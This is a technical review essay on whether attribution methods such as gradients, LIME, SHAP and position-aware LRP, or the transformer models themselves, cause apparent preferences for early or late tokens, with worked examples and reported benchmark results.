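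Special tokens can cause a similar pattern. ferret sets LIME's scores for [CLS] and [SEP] to zero but keeps vanilla gradient's scores for them. A position profile that includes special tokens could therefore show a spike at the first position for vanilla gradient but not for LIME. This probably doesn't explain the result here, because such a spike should not vanish when the punctuation changes.

In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose distribution over positions differed most from those of the other methods was also the furthest from an even spread. That method was vanilla gradient in five cases and Partition SHAP in the sixth. Kamp, Bakker and Blok conclude that a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be biased.

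Disagreement with other methods is a reasonable warning sign of positional bias, but a method can also disagree because it lacks a preference that most of the others share. In ModernBERT on the full-stop-and-comma data, for example, LIME was close to an even spread (0.07), yet only vanilla gradient was further from the other methods.

LIME may also look unbiased across positions because its estimates are noisy. ferret limits the number of masked versions to the square of the token count. For a sequence of 20 tokens plus two special tokens, that is 484 out of more than four million possible combinations. Noisy estimates would scatter the top scores over many positions.

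### A model that guesses can still favour a position

Kamp, Bakker and Blok argue that the bias probably comes from the methods and not from the models, because their design controls for both words and positions. But this doesn't follow from random labels alone. Consider a model whose output for class 1 is

$$f(x) = 0.5 + 0.01\,s(x_1)$$

where $s(x_1)$ is 1 if the first token is a comma and −1 if it is a full stop. With random labels, this model is right half the time. Yet its output depends entirely on the first token, so a faithful method should report exactly that. If we took the distance from an even spread as a measure of method bias, we would blame the method for a preference that belongs to the model.

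Random labels don't teach a model to prefer one position, but the model could easily have picked up a preference in pretraining, and random labels give it no reason to lose that preference. For example, Yu and colleagues found that ModernBERT-base gave slightly more weight to the start of a document before they trained it for search.

Fine-tuning on random labels can also teach a model to depend on its input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes an earlier test in which researchers trained models on shuffled labels until their accuracy on the training data exceeded 95%. Such models have memorised arbitrary labels, and they can only do that by using features of the inputs. Their predictions on new data are still no better than chance. (That test had a different purpose. It compared the explanations of these models with those of normally trained ones, to see whether the explanations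 changed at all.)

Comparisons that change only the model or only the method are more informative. On distinct punctuation marks, vanilla gradient had a positional bias of 0.44 in BERT and 0.05 in ModernBERT. The method and sequences were the same, so the difference must come from the models or from how the method responds to them. On full stops and commas, ModernBERT's scores were 0.07 with LIME and 0.66 with vanilla gradient. Both scores are for the same trained models, so the difference must come from the methods. The results therefore show effects of both model and method, and Bias-attr isolates the method's effect better than Bias-agg does.

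### Disagreement without error

Even Bias-attr doesn't isolate method bias completely, because two methods can both be right about the same model and still disagree. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give the reason in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, gradients and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simple linear one in some neighbourhood of the input:

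$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the linear approximation, $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x_0$, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits. The methods differ in which changes they use and how they measure the fit. Vanilla gradient uses only tiny changes to the embeddings, while LIME removes whole tokens.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if the model isn't itself linear, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in another. Take a model with two inputs, both equal to 1:

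$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\, 2x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

The first term is at its ceiling, like the output of the toy review, so the gradients are 0 and 0.5, and the second position looks more important. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by only 0.5. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives 1 and 0.5. A model that saturates on its opening words could therefore have high gradients at the end of a text and high removal scores at the start. Bias-attr would count this difference as bias, even though neither method is in error.

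Taking absolute values can have a similar effect. Suppose that in a four-token text the first token is equally likely to push the output up or down by 0.9, and each of the others is equally likely to push it up or down by 0.1. An unsigned score always ranks the first token highest, so the distribution of top-ranked positions is 0.74 from an even spread. A signed score for one fixed class ranks the first token highest only in the half of the texts where it supports that class. In the other half, one of the remaining tokens ranks highest, and the distance falls to 0.22. If we instead explained whichever class the model predicts, both scores would give 0.74, since the first token always decides the prediction. So vanilla gradient could have the strongest positional bias in an experiment partly because it doesn't distinguish support from opposition.

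Agreement among the six methods doesn't prove that a bias comes from the model, because several of them rely on gradients and could share an error.

### Vanilla gradient and planted words

If vanilla gradient always had a strong preference for certain positions, it should often miss important words elsewhere. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that bears on this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They inserted special tokens at random positions in movie reviews and Wikipedia comments, and let those tokens determine the label. They used three datasets and three kinds of rule:

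- One token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if a second special token is also present.
- The order of two tokens decides the label.

BERT models trained on a mixture of normal and altered texts scored at least 99.7% on test sets where every text contained the planted tokens. Models that had never seen the rule scored 50% on the same texts. The researchers therefore knew which tokens the predictions depended on, and could check whether each method ranked them at the top. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted ones, counting one or two per text depending on the rule:

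| Method, applied to BERT | Lowest of nine datasets | Highest of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of signed entries | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, [PAD] baseline | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| LIME with [MASK], 3,000 samples | 0.58 | 0.99 |

The unsigned gradient scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine datasets, whether Bastings and colleagues added up absolute values, as ferret does, or used the length of the gradient vector. It did best here, although it has the strongest positional bias in most of the random-label experiments.

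The two results are compatible. A planted token that fully determines the label should have a much higher gradient than the rest of the text, so a slight preference for some position wouldn't change the ranking. With random labels there is no such token, and small differences determine which position ranks first. If this explanation is right, positional preferences matter most when the evidence is weak or many tokens contribute about equally. But Bastings and colleagues didn't test ModernBERT and used one trained model per setting, so their experiment doesn't rule out the early preference that Kamp, Bakker and Blok found.

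The results also suggest caution about some of ferret's other defaults. On most of the datasets, integrated gradients found the planted tokens much more often with a [MASK] baseline than with a [PAD] baseline. ferret's unmultiplied version of integrated gradients also sums signed entries, and summing them worked badly for plain gradients.

### Why two standard faithfulness scores stayed near zero

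Kamp, Bakker and Blok checked whether common tests of faithfulness would have revealed the bias. They used two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ for text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation marks as most important. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

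$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when we remove the marked tokens, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only the marked tokens, so a low value is good. An invented example shows how they work:

| Case | Full text | Marked tokens removed | Marked tokens only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model, good explanation | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
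| Confident model, poor explanation | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Model that always answers 0.5, any explanation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, no explanation can do better than another. The sufficiency of zero would look like a perfect result on its own.

The models trained on random labels gave results much like those in the last row. On the data with distinct punctuation marks, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method and both models, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. Vanilla gradient scored 0.00 on both measures, although in BERT its attributions were far from evenly spread across positions (0.44) and vocabulary (0.34). Kamp, Bakker and Blok conclude that these measures can't detect attribution bias in a model that has failed to learn its task. They suggest using the measures to check the model instead, since values near zero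 indicate that it found no pattern to exploit.

But values near zero don't rule out model bias. The guessing model above, which depends only on its first token, gives its predicted class a probability of 0.51. Removing that token lowers this to 0.50, so a perfectly faithful explanation would score 0.01 on comprehensiveness and 0.00 on sufficiency, both well within the range of the published values.

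The near-zero values also suggest that the large positional biases are in rankings of very small effects, because the output barely changes whichever tokens one removes. However, the averages could conceal larger shifts in opposite directions in individual texts. The −0.07 for Partition SHAP on ModernBERT shows that the output did depend somewhat on the tokens, because the marked token alone gave a higher probability than the full sequence.

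When a model makes a confident prediction, the two measures do distinguish between explanations. For the sentence about the nap, Attanasio and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.41 and a sufficiency of 0.09 for Partition SHAP, compared with 0.01 and 0.53 for LIME. Their library discards tokens with negative scores, then averages the results over ten cutoffs, from the top 10% of tokens to all of them.

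Averaging over whole texts removes most of the information about position, so a test for positional bias has to compare attribution scores with measured effects at each position.

### Six orders of three sentences

Because random sequences are unlike ordinary text, Kamp, Bakker and Blok also trained BERT and ModernBERT on a learnable task, which was to recognise statements about causes and effects in texts on subjects such as climate change, traffic congestion and Russian politics. Each input consisted of either three sentences that all described a causal relation or three that didn't. The researchers put every triple into all six orders, which gave 5,400 inputs for training and 600 for testing. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98.

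If sentence A contains the strongest causal signal, it comes first in two of the six orders (ABC and ACB), second in two (BAC and CAB) and last in two (BCA and CBA). The baseline is therefore one third for each position if a method always selects the sentence with the strongest signal. The researchers also drew the sentences of each triple at random, so reordering them didn't destroy a coherent passage, a problem Jiang and colleagues couldn't avoid when they shuffled the passages for their reranker.

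BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially for texts without causal statements. This matches the late preference on the artificial data. ModernBERT's explanations were nearly even for texts without causal statements, with distances of 0.01 to 0.03. For texts with causal statements, the distances ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP. With three positions, a distance of 0.11 could mean that one sentence gets the top score 46% of the time and the other two 27% each. A distance of 0.03 corresponds to about 37% for the favoured sentence.

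The biases were much smaller than on random sequences, although the distances aren't strictly comparable because there are three positions here instead of 20. For texts with causal statements, vanilla gradient was no longer the most biased method; integrated gradients was the most biased in BERT, and Partition SHAP in ModernBERT. A method's behaviour on random data is evidently a poor guide to its ranking on a real task.

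The bias toward later positions in BERT's attribution scores could still come from the model rather than the attribution method. Any one of three causal sentences is enough to determine the label, so a model that read only the last sentence could classify these texts almost perfectly. Training on all six sentence orders gives the model no reason to favour a particular position, but it doesn't penalise the model for favouring one.

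The same redundancy can also create a preference in the attribution method, and Partition SHAP shows how. Suppose a model answers 1 if at least one of three equally strong causal sentences is present, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary Shapley values give each sentence one third. But if the method groups the first two sentences together, it first divides the credit equally between the group and the third sentence, and only then splits the group's half:

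| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Partition SHAP, first two grouped | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Partition SHAP, last two grouped | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model treats the three sentences identically, so the higher score at one end comes entirely from the method. According to the SHAP documentation, the two kinds of value would be the same for a linear model. It is unknown whether grouping contributed to the 0.11 in ModernBERT, but the example shows that a widely used method can add its own positional preference, which can favor either end.

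### The same method on three tasks

In *Towards Explainability in NLP*, Dong, Guan and colleagues (2022) also found that the direction of the preference changes with the task. They used SHAP to score words for three fine-tuned encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They took 1,000 test texts from each of three datasets and averaged the relative positions of the highest-scoring words, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end.

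For film-review sentiment (SST-2) and news topics (AG News), the top words were spread fairly evenly, with slightly more in the first half. For SNLI, where the model must decide how a second sentence relates to a first, they leaned towards the second half. The lean became stronger when Dong and colleagues narrowed the selection from the top 30% of words to the top 10%.

A constant preference in SHAP for early or late positions can't explain both results. Differences in content are a more natural explanation, since news stories often reveal their topic early, and in SNLI the second sentence is the claim the model has to judge. But Dong and colleagues didn't move any text, so the models could also have learned different positional preferences for different tasks. Their averages could hide a preference as well. If half of the top words were at the very start and half at the very end, the average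 position would be 0.5, the same as for an even spread.

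## What is lost when an attribution method ignores positional encoding?

Attribution scores can also go wrong when a method ignores part of the model's input. For example, BERT's position vectors can affect its output, but a method that scores only the words leaves that effect out of the explanation.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that all earlier versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers ignore positional encoding. The paper's position-aware LRP assigns part of the relevance to position. This makes explanations more complete, but it doesn't remove a preference for early tokens and can even raise their scores.

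### Conservation in LRP

LRP is meant to keep the total relevance the same at every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f(x)$$

In practice the tokens don't receive all of it. Suppose a neuron adds inputs of 2 and 1 to a constant bias of 1, and has a relevance of 1. The inputs get 0.5 and 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 belongs to the bias. *Playing the network backward* (2026) accordingly describes conservation as holding up to the share that biases and stabilizers absorb. (A stabilizer is a small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero.)

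Normalization causes a much bigger loss if one simply uses gradient times input. The sum of those scores measures how the output would change if the whole embedding grew slightly, and normalization cancels any such growth. *XAI for Transformers* gives the surviving fraction as

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance passes back through layer normalization. CP-LRP avoids this loss by treating the standard deviation as a constant. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows back only through the values.

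Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the attention weights, to the queries and keys. Their method has a rule for each kind of operation:

- **Linear layers** divide relevance among their inputs in proportion to what each contributed, and biases keep their share.
- **Normalization and activation functions** pass relevance on unchanged.
- **Products** give half to each factor, because setting either factor to zero would make the product zero.
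- **Softmax** passes on only part of the relevance and treats the rest as belonging to a hidden bias. Even when all its inputs are zero, softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$, and no input can take credit for that.

Achtibat and colleagues tested this on film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, a decoder. They removed tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72 and integrated gradients 1.23, where higher is better. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, still uses the rules.

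The choice of propagation rules can change the score of the first token. When Achtibat and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 a question about a passage on Mount Everest, CP-LRP assigned strong relevance to the start-of-sequence token, while AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to the token with the answer. This is one example, but the model and text were the same, so the difference came from the method.

### Splitting a word from its position

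None of these rules assigns relevance to position separately. In a model with added position vectors, the input to the first layer is $z_i = E_i + P_i$, where $E_i$ is the word's vector and $P_i$ is the position's. The relevance of $z_i$ is the sum of the relevance of these two parts, so a method that reports only the word's part omits the position's contribution. This argument is the full proof of Bakish and colleagues' first lemma.

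Whether a method loses this share depends on how far back it traces the scores. *XAI for Transformers* checked conservation on embeddings that already included the position vectors, so nothing positional was missing, but each token's score combined the effects of the word and its position. A method loses the positional share when it goes one step further back and keeps only the word's part or, in a vision model, when it continues to the pixels.

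Bakish and colleagues redefine the input as a set of pairs, each consisting of a token and its position. For added vectors, they divide relevance in proportion to the two values, separately for each entry of the embedding:

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

The word's share follows the same formula with $E_i$ on top. If an entry has a word value of 0.6, a position value of 0.4 and a relevance of 1, the word gets 0.6 and the position gets 0.4. (BERT also adds a segment vector, so there the split would have to be three-way.)

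The result is less intuitive when the values have opposite signs. With a word value of 1.2 and a position value of −0.9, the sum is 0.3. If the relevance to be split is 1, the word gets $1.2/0.3 = 4$ and the position gets $-0.9/0.3 = -3$. The shares still add up to 1, but each is several times larger in magnitude than the original relevance. If the position value were −1.1, the shares would be 12 and −11.

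In a real network the shares should be less erratic than this, because the relevance changes along with the sum. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient. If a value of 0.3 has a relevance of 1, its modified gradient is 3.33. If the gradient stays at 3.33 when the position value moves to −1.1, the entry's relevance falls to 0.33 and the shares become 4 and −3.67. Cancellation therefore makes the shares large compared with their total, but doesn't necessarily make them grow without bound.

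### Rotary encoding

RoPE has no position vector to receive a share. In every layer, it multiplies the query and key at position $i$ by a rotation matrix that depends on $i$. Bakish and colleagues treat this matrix as an input of its own and apply AttnLRP's rule for products, which gives it half the relevance of each rotated vector:

$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i)$$

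Here $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ are the rotated query and key. Suppose an attention operation has a relevance of 1 and softmax absorbs nothing. The values and the attention weights each get 0.5. The weights' share is split into 0.25 for the rotated queries and 0.25 for the rotated keys, and half of each goes to the rotations, so position gets 0.25 in total. The method stores each layer's positional relevance separately and adds up the amounts at the end.

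The equal split is a convention. At position 0 the rotation angle is zero, so the query and key don't change, yet the rotation still gets half their relevance. A head that almost completely ignored word order would also give half to position. A token's positional relevance under RoPE therefore depends on how much relevance reaches its query and key, and doesn't measure how much the model relies on word order.

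The size of the share also depends on how one writes the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, AttnLRP's rule gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

The same thing happens with RoPE, where an attention score depends on a query, a key and the rotation between them. Bakish and colleagues rotate the query and key separately, as real models do, so position gets half of the score's relevance. Applying a single combined rotation to the key alone would produce the same scores, but position would get only a quarter of the relevance.

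It is also doubtful that earlier methods lost any relevance with RoPE. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rule for RoPE conserves relevance, but the proof assumes that standard LRP already does. If that assumption holds, the earlier methods lost no relevance, and the new rule moves relevance from words to positions. Their proof that relevance is lost applies only to position vectors added at the input.

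### A model that reads only positions

Bakish and colleagues also argue that ignoring position can make an explanation unfaithful. They construct a tiny decoder with two input tokens and ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance. Its query, key and value weights are all zero, so attention depends only on the distance between the tokens, and every value equals a constant $b$. The output at the second position is therefore always $b$, but standard LRP gives both tokens a score of zero.

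They call this explanation unfaithful, but zero seems right for the words, since replacing either with another word wouldn't change the output. Deleting the first token would change the output from $b$ to 0, because the distance term would disappear too. The example is a good argument for giving position its own score, but not for giving the words higher scores. It also leaves out softmax, with which the attention weights would add up to one and the output would be $b$ even without the first token.

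### Results on text

The preprint of *Revisiting LRP* evaluates explanations with two measures that *XAI for Transformers* also used:

- **AUAC** (area under the activation curve) starts with a text of placeholder tokens and restores the real ones, most relevant first. It averages the probability of the correct class along the way, so higher is better. Suppose one word in a four-word text raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and the others do nothing. A method that ranks this word first scores 0.9, and one that ranks it last scores 0.6.
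- **AU-MSE** (area under the mean squared error) starts with the full text and replaces the least relevant tokens first. It averages the squared change in the model's raw output, so lower is better.

Bakish and colleagues apply both measures to both procedures, which they call generation (restoring tokens) and pruning (replacing them). With LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, the results were:

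| Scores used | AUAC, generation | AU-MSE, generation | AUAC, pruning | AU-MSE, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| Combined | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |

The combined scores did best on all four measures. In generation, AU-MSE fell by 14.5%, while AUAC rose by only 0.017.

Positional relevance alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP, but this doesn't mean that word order alone could explain the predictions. Under RoPE, a token's positional relevance is half of the relevance that reaches its rotated query and key, which depend on the word as well as its position. An important word that attracts attention will therefore get high "positional" relevance too.

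The results for a smaller model, Tiny-LLaMA, were less consistent. In generation, the combined scores lowered AU-MSE by 39%, from 8.065 to 4.915. Bakish and colleagues report a 51% drop for their approach, but that figure matches the position-only scores, which reached 3.918. In pruning, AttnLRP was slightly better than the combined scores, at 4.030 compared with 4.082.

They also tested LLaMA-3 8B without fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions and on predicting the next token of Wikipedia articles. The generation results were:

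| Scores used | AUAC, multiple choice | AU-MSE, multiple choice | AUAC, next token | AU-MSE, next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.399 | 0.559 | 41.704 |
| Position only | 0.374 | 61.014 | 0.557 | 40.538 |
| Combined | 0.377 | 61.285 | 0.562 | 40.474 |

The gains on the next-token task were small, about 0.5% for AUAC and 3% for AU-MSE, and the tables include no margins of error. Bakish and colleagues suggest that shifts in relevance matter less here because the Wikipedia texts are long.

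### Separate stores and positive scores

The final step of the method discards all negative relevance. For each token, it adds up the positive entries of the word's relevance and the positive entries in every layer's positional store:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_d R(E_i)_d^{+} + \sum_{\text{layers } k}\sum_d R(P_{i,k})_d^{+}$$

The plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero, which is why separate stores matter. If a position has a relevance of 0.5 in one layer and −0.4 in another, separate stores contribute 0.5 to its score, while a shared store would contribute 0.1.

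When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate stores on the IMDB task, AUAC fell from 0.796 to 0.759 in generation and from 0.790 to 0.758 in pruning. AU-MSE rose from 6.521 to 7.124 in generation and from 6.325 to 7.158 in pruning. Without the separate stores, the method was worse than plain AttnLRP on three of these four measures. Including position was therefore not enough to improve the explanations, and the gain depended on how the method combined the layers.

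The final map doesn't conserve relevance. The entry with shares of 4 and −3 had a relevance of 1, but it adds 4 to the token's score. The conservation lemmas apply to the signed relevance, before the final map is computed. It is a little odd to object that earlier methods violate conservation and then give it up, although the better test results may justify the choice.

Discarding negative entries causes other problems. In the toy review "Superb, though slow", a map of this kind couldn't show that "slow" counted against the verdict. Worse, the filter applies to each entry separately, so a word with entries of 5 and −5 gets a score of 5 even though its total contribution is zero. Unless the AttnLRP scores in the comparison were filtered the same way, some of the improvement could come from the filter rather than the positional relevance.

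### Results on images

The vision experiments used three sizes of DeiT, an image encoder that reads a picture as a sequence of patches. Bakish and colleagues masked the least relevant parts of the image first, which should do little harm to accuracy. On this test, the combined scores beat AttnLRP for every model size, raising the area under the accuracy curve for the predicted class by an average of 3.97 points.

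Masking the most relevant parts first should make accuracy collapse, so lower is better. Here AttnLRP won half the comparisons:

| DeiT size | Predicted class, AttnLRP | Predicted class, combined | Correct class, AttnLRP | Correct class, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.784 | 9.918 | 8.032 | 9.237 |
| Small | 10.511 | 9.135 | 9.761 | 8.477 |
| Tiny | 2.796 | 3.579 | 2.503 | 3.214 |

So including position helped to identify the unimportant parts of an image, but not consistently the most important ones. This fits the heat maps, where positional relevance spreads over a whole bird or shark while AttnLRP highlights a few patches. The combined maps also matched the outlines of objects better. For the smallest model, including position raised the overlap from 52.9% to 55.9%. This makes the maps more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful, because a model doesn't need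 the whole bird to recognise it.

DeiT also provides the only measurements of how much relevance a word-only or patch-only map would miss. Positional relevance made up 16.75% of the total in the smallest model, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest.

### What this means for early tokens

Restoring the positional share can make early tokens look more important. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of two words and their positions, and has learned a large positive position vector for the first place:

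| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Word's relevance | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Position's relevance | 0.8 | 0 |
| Combined score | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The output is 1.6. The word scores add up to only 0.8, so they leave half of the output unexplained and make the second token look more important. The combined scores account for the full output and rank the first token highest. But replacing the first word with a neutral one would lower the output by only 0.2, because the position vector adds 0.8 whatever word is there. A reader who saw the combined score on a heat map would probably attribute it to the word.

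An attribution method could report a token's positional relevance separately from the relevance of its content and still satisfy conservation. Achtibat and colleagues similarly treat the relevance of a bias as preserved although no word receives it. Separate scores are more useful than their sum for checking whether a model favours early tokens.

A method can also leave position out without losing anything. Suppose integrated gradients uses a baseline of [PAD] tokens in the same places as the real words. The position vectors are identical in the baseline and the text, so they cancel in the difference $x - x'$ and get no score. The scores still add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and the baseline output $f(x')$ already includes whatever the positions contribute on their own. If the model gives the first word extra weight, that weight still affects the word's gradient. So a word-only score can reveal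 a bias toward early words, although it doesn't attribute that bias to position.

The only language models Bakish and colleagues tested were LLaMA decoders with RoPE, and their only encoder was DeiT, which processes images. There are therefore no results on text for the rule that BERT would need, even though BERT's position vectors remain easy to read from the hidden embeddings through most of the network. ModernBERT uses RoPE but has no causal mask, so results from LLaMA may not carry over to it.

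The underlying AttnLRP rules may also suit BERT less well than LLaMA. You and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews and compared several methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one masks a single token. The average correlations were:

| Method | SST (short sentences) | IMDB (full reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
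| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

On the short sentences, AttnLRP agreed with leave-one-out much less than CP-LRP did, although it did slightly better than CP-LRP when You and colleagues removed many tokens in order of relevance. They trace much of this weaker agreement to softmax in the middle and later layers, where stopping relevance from flowing through the attention weights helped most.

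In a rotary encoder, position-aware LRP can't assign relevance to the rotations if it is combined with CP-LRP, because the rotations get relevance only through the queries and keys, and CP-LRP sends none there. The rule for position vectors that are added to token embeddings works with any version of LRP, so one could combine it with CP-LRP in BERT.

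## How can one tell whether the model or the method favours early tokens?

A model that favours early tokens and a method that favours them can produce the same pattern of scores across positions. To tell them apart, one has to compare the attribution scores with how much the model's output depends on each position. The test below illustrates this comparison and is not a published protocol.

### Comparing scores with effects

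1. **Rotate the content.** Cut each text into segments, such as sentences, and put every segment in every position. Three sentences need three orders: ABC, BCA and CAB.
2. **Average the scores.** Run the attribution method on every version, add up the token scores within each segment, and average the totals by position.
3. **Measure the effects.** In the same versions, mask one position at a time, record how much the output falls, and average the falls by position.
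4. **Use one scale.** Divide each profile by its sum, so that both add up to 1.
5. **Compare** the two profiles position by position.

Every position has held the same sentences, so differences in content can't explain a slope in either profile. Suppose two models both have attribution scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for the three positions. Masking those positions in turn lowers the output by 0.180, 0.165 and 0.155 in model A, and by 0.240, 0.155 and 0.105 in model B.

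| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scores, both models | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of effects, model A | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Share of effects, model B | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

For both models, the first position's share of the scores is 0.17 above an even third. Model A's real dependence on that position accounts for only 0.03 of this excess, which suggests that the method favours early tokens. In Model B, real dependence accounts for 0.15, which suggests that the model itself favours them.

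Correlation is the wrong measure for comparing the profiles, because it ignores how steep the slopes are, and the test depends on that steepness. The scores and model A's effects have a correlation of 0.997 because both fall from left to right in similar proportions.

Signs also need to be handled the same way for scores and effects. If some sentences count against the prediction, signed values can add up to almost zero, and dividing by that sum gives meaningless shares. Using absolute values for both scores and effects avoids this. A similar problem arises if the output barely changes no matter what one masks, as with the random-label models of Kamp and colleagues.

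A gap between the profiles can arise without an error in the method. Han and colleagues showed that gradients describe small changes and masking describes large ones, so the two can legitimately disagree about a nonlinear model. But a gap does mean the scores are a poor guide to what would happen if the text were missing, which is probably how many readers interpret them.

### Masked text is unnatural

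The effects in step 3 are only as good as the masking. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an example from a film-review classifier. They removed words from "The beautiful images and solemn words" one after another, either replacing them with BERT's token for unknown words or deleting them. The table shows the predicted probability that the review is positive:

| Words removed so far | Replaced | Deleted |
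|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| All except "words" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

Replacing the same three words lowers the review's positive score by 27 percentage points, while deleting them lowers it by 11. Deleting more words then raises the score again, although the remaining text contains nothing positive.

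Crothers and colleagues found that masking more tokens moved the embeddings of masked texts further from those of normal texts. The effect on the output depended heavily on the model. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers detected toxic comments about equally well in a set of Wikipedia comments, but RoBERTa's prediction never changed during masking for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. The researchers conclude that masking can help compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models. The test above compares scores and effects within one model, and it masks only one segment at a time, which should disturb the input less.

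Even mild masking can push predictions in a consistent direction. This is called missingness bias, and Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, illustrate it with a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class $c$ on masked inputs ($q_c$) and on full inputs ($p_c$):

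$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model predicts "positive" for half of the full texts and 80% of the masked ones, the result is 0.19. It would be zero if masking left the class frequencies unchanged.

A skew of this kind can make a model bias look like a method bias. Suppose the text at the three positions really contributes 0.048, 0.031 and 0.021, in the same proportions as for model B, but every mask also lowers the output by 0.10 because the input is unusual. The measured effects are then 0.148, 0.131 and 0.121, which give shares of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. These shares are almost the same as model A's, so we would wrongly attribute the bias to the method. One could check for this by masking a neutral sentence at each position and measuring how much the output changes.

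Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the outputs with a small linear layer, $R(z) = Wz + b$, where $z$ holds the model's raw class scores. They train it so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the full input. This takes little compute and requires no access to the model's internals. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with medical questions and on image and table models, and found that separate corrections for different amounts of masking reduced the skew further.

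The correction has two weaknesses in a positional test. It uses only the outputs, so it can't remove a skew that depends on where the mask falls. It also treats every change of class as an error, even when the mask hid the decisive words, so it could shrink real effects.

Another remedy is to train the model on masked text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. Explanations that rely on masking then became consistently more faithful. But a model trained on text whose opening is often masked may learn to use later evidence, so the result of a positional test would apply to this model and not to one fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

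### Deletion moves the rest of the text

Deleting a segment leaves no strange tokens in the input, but it shifts the text after it, much as the filler did in Lee and colleagues' tests. Deletions near the start shift the most text. If the shift itself affects the output, the measured effects of early segments will be too high, and a bias in the method could be mistaken for a bias in the model.

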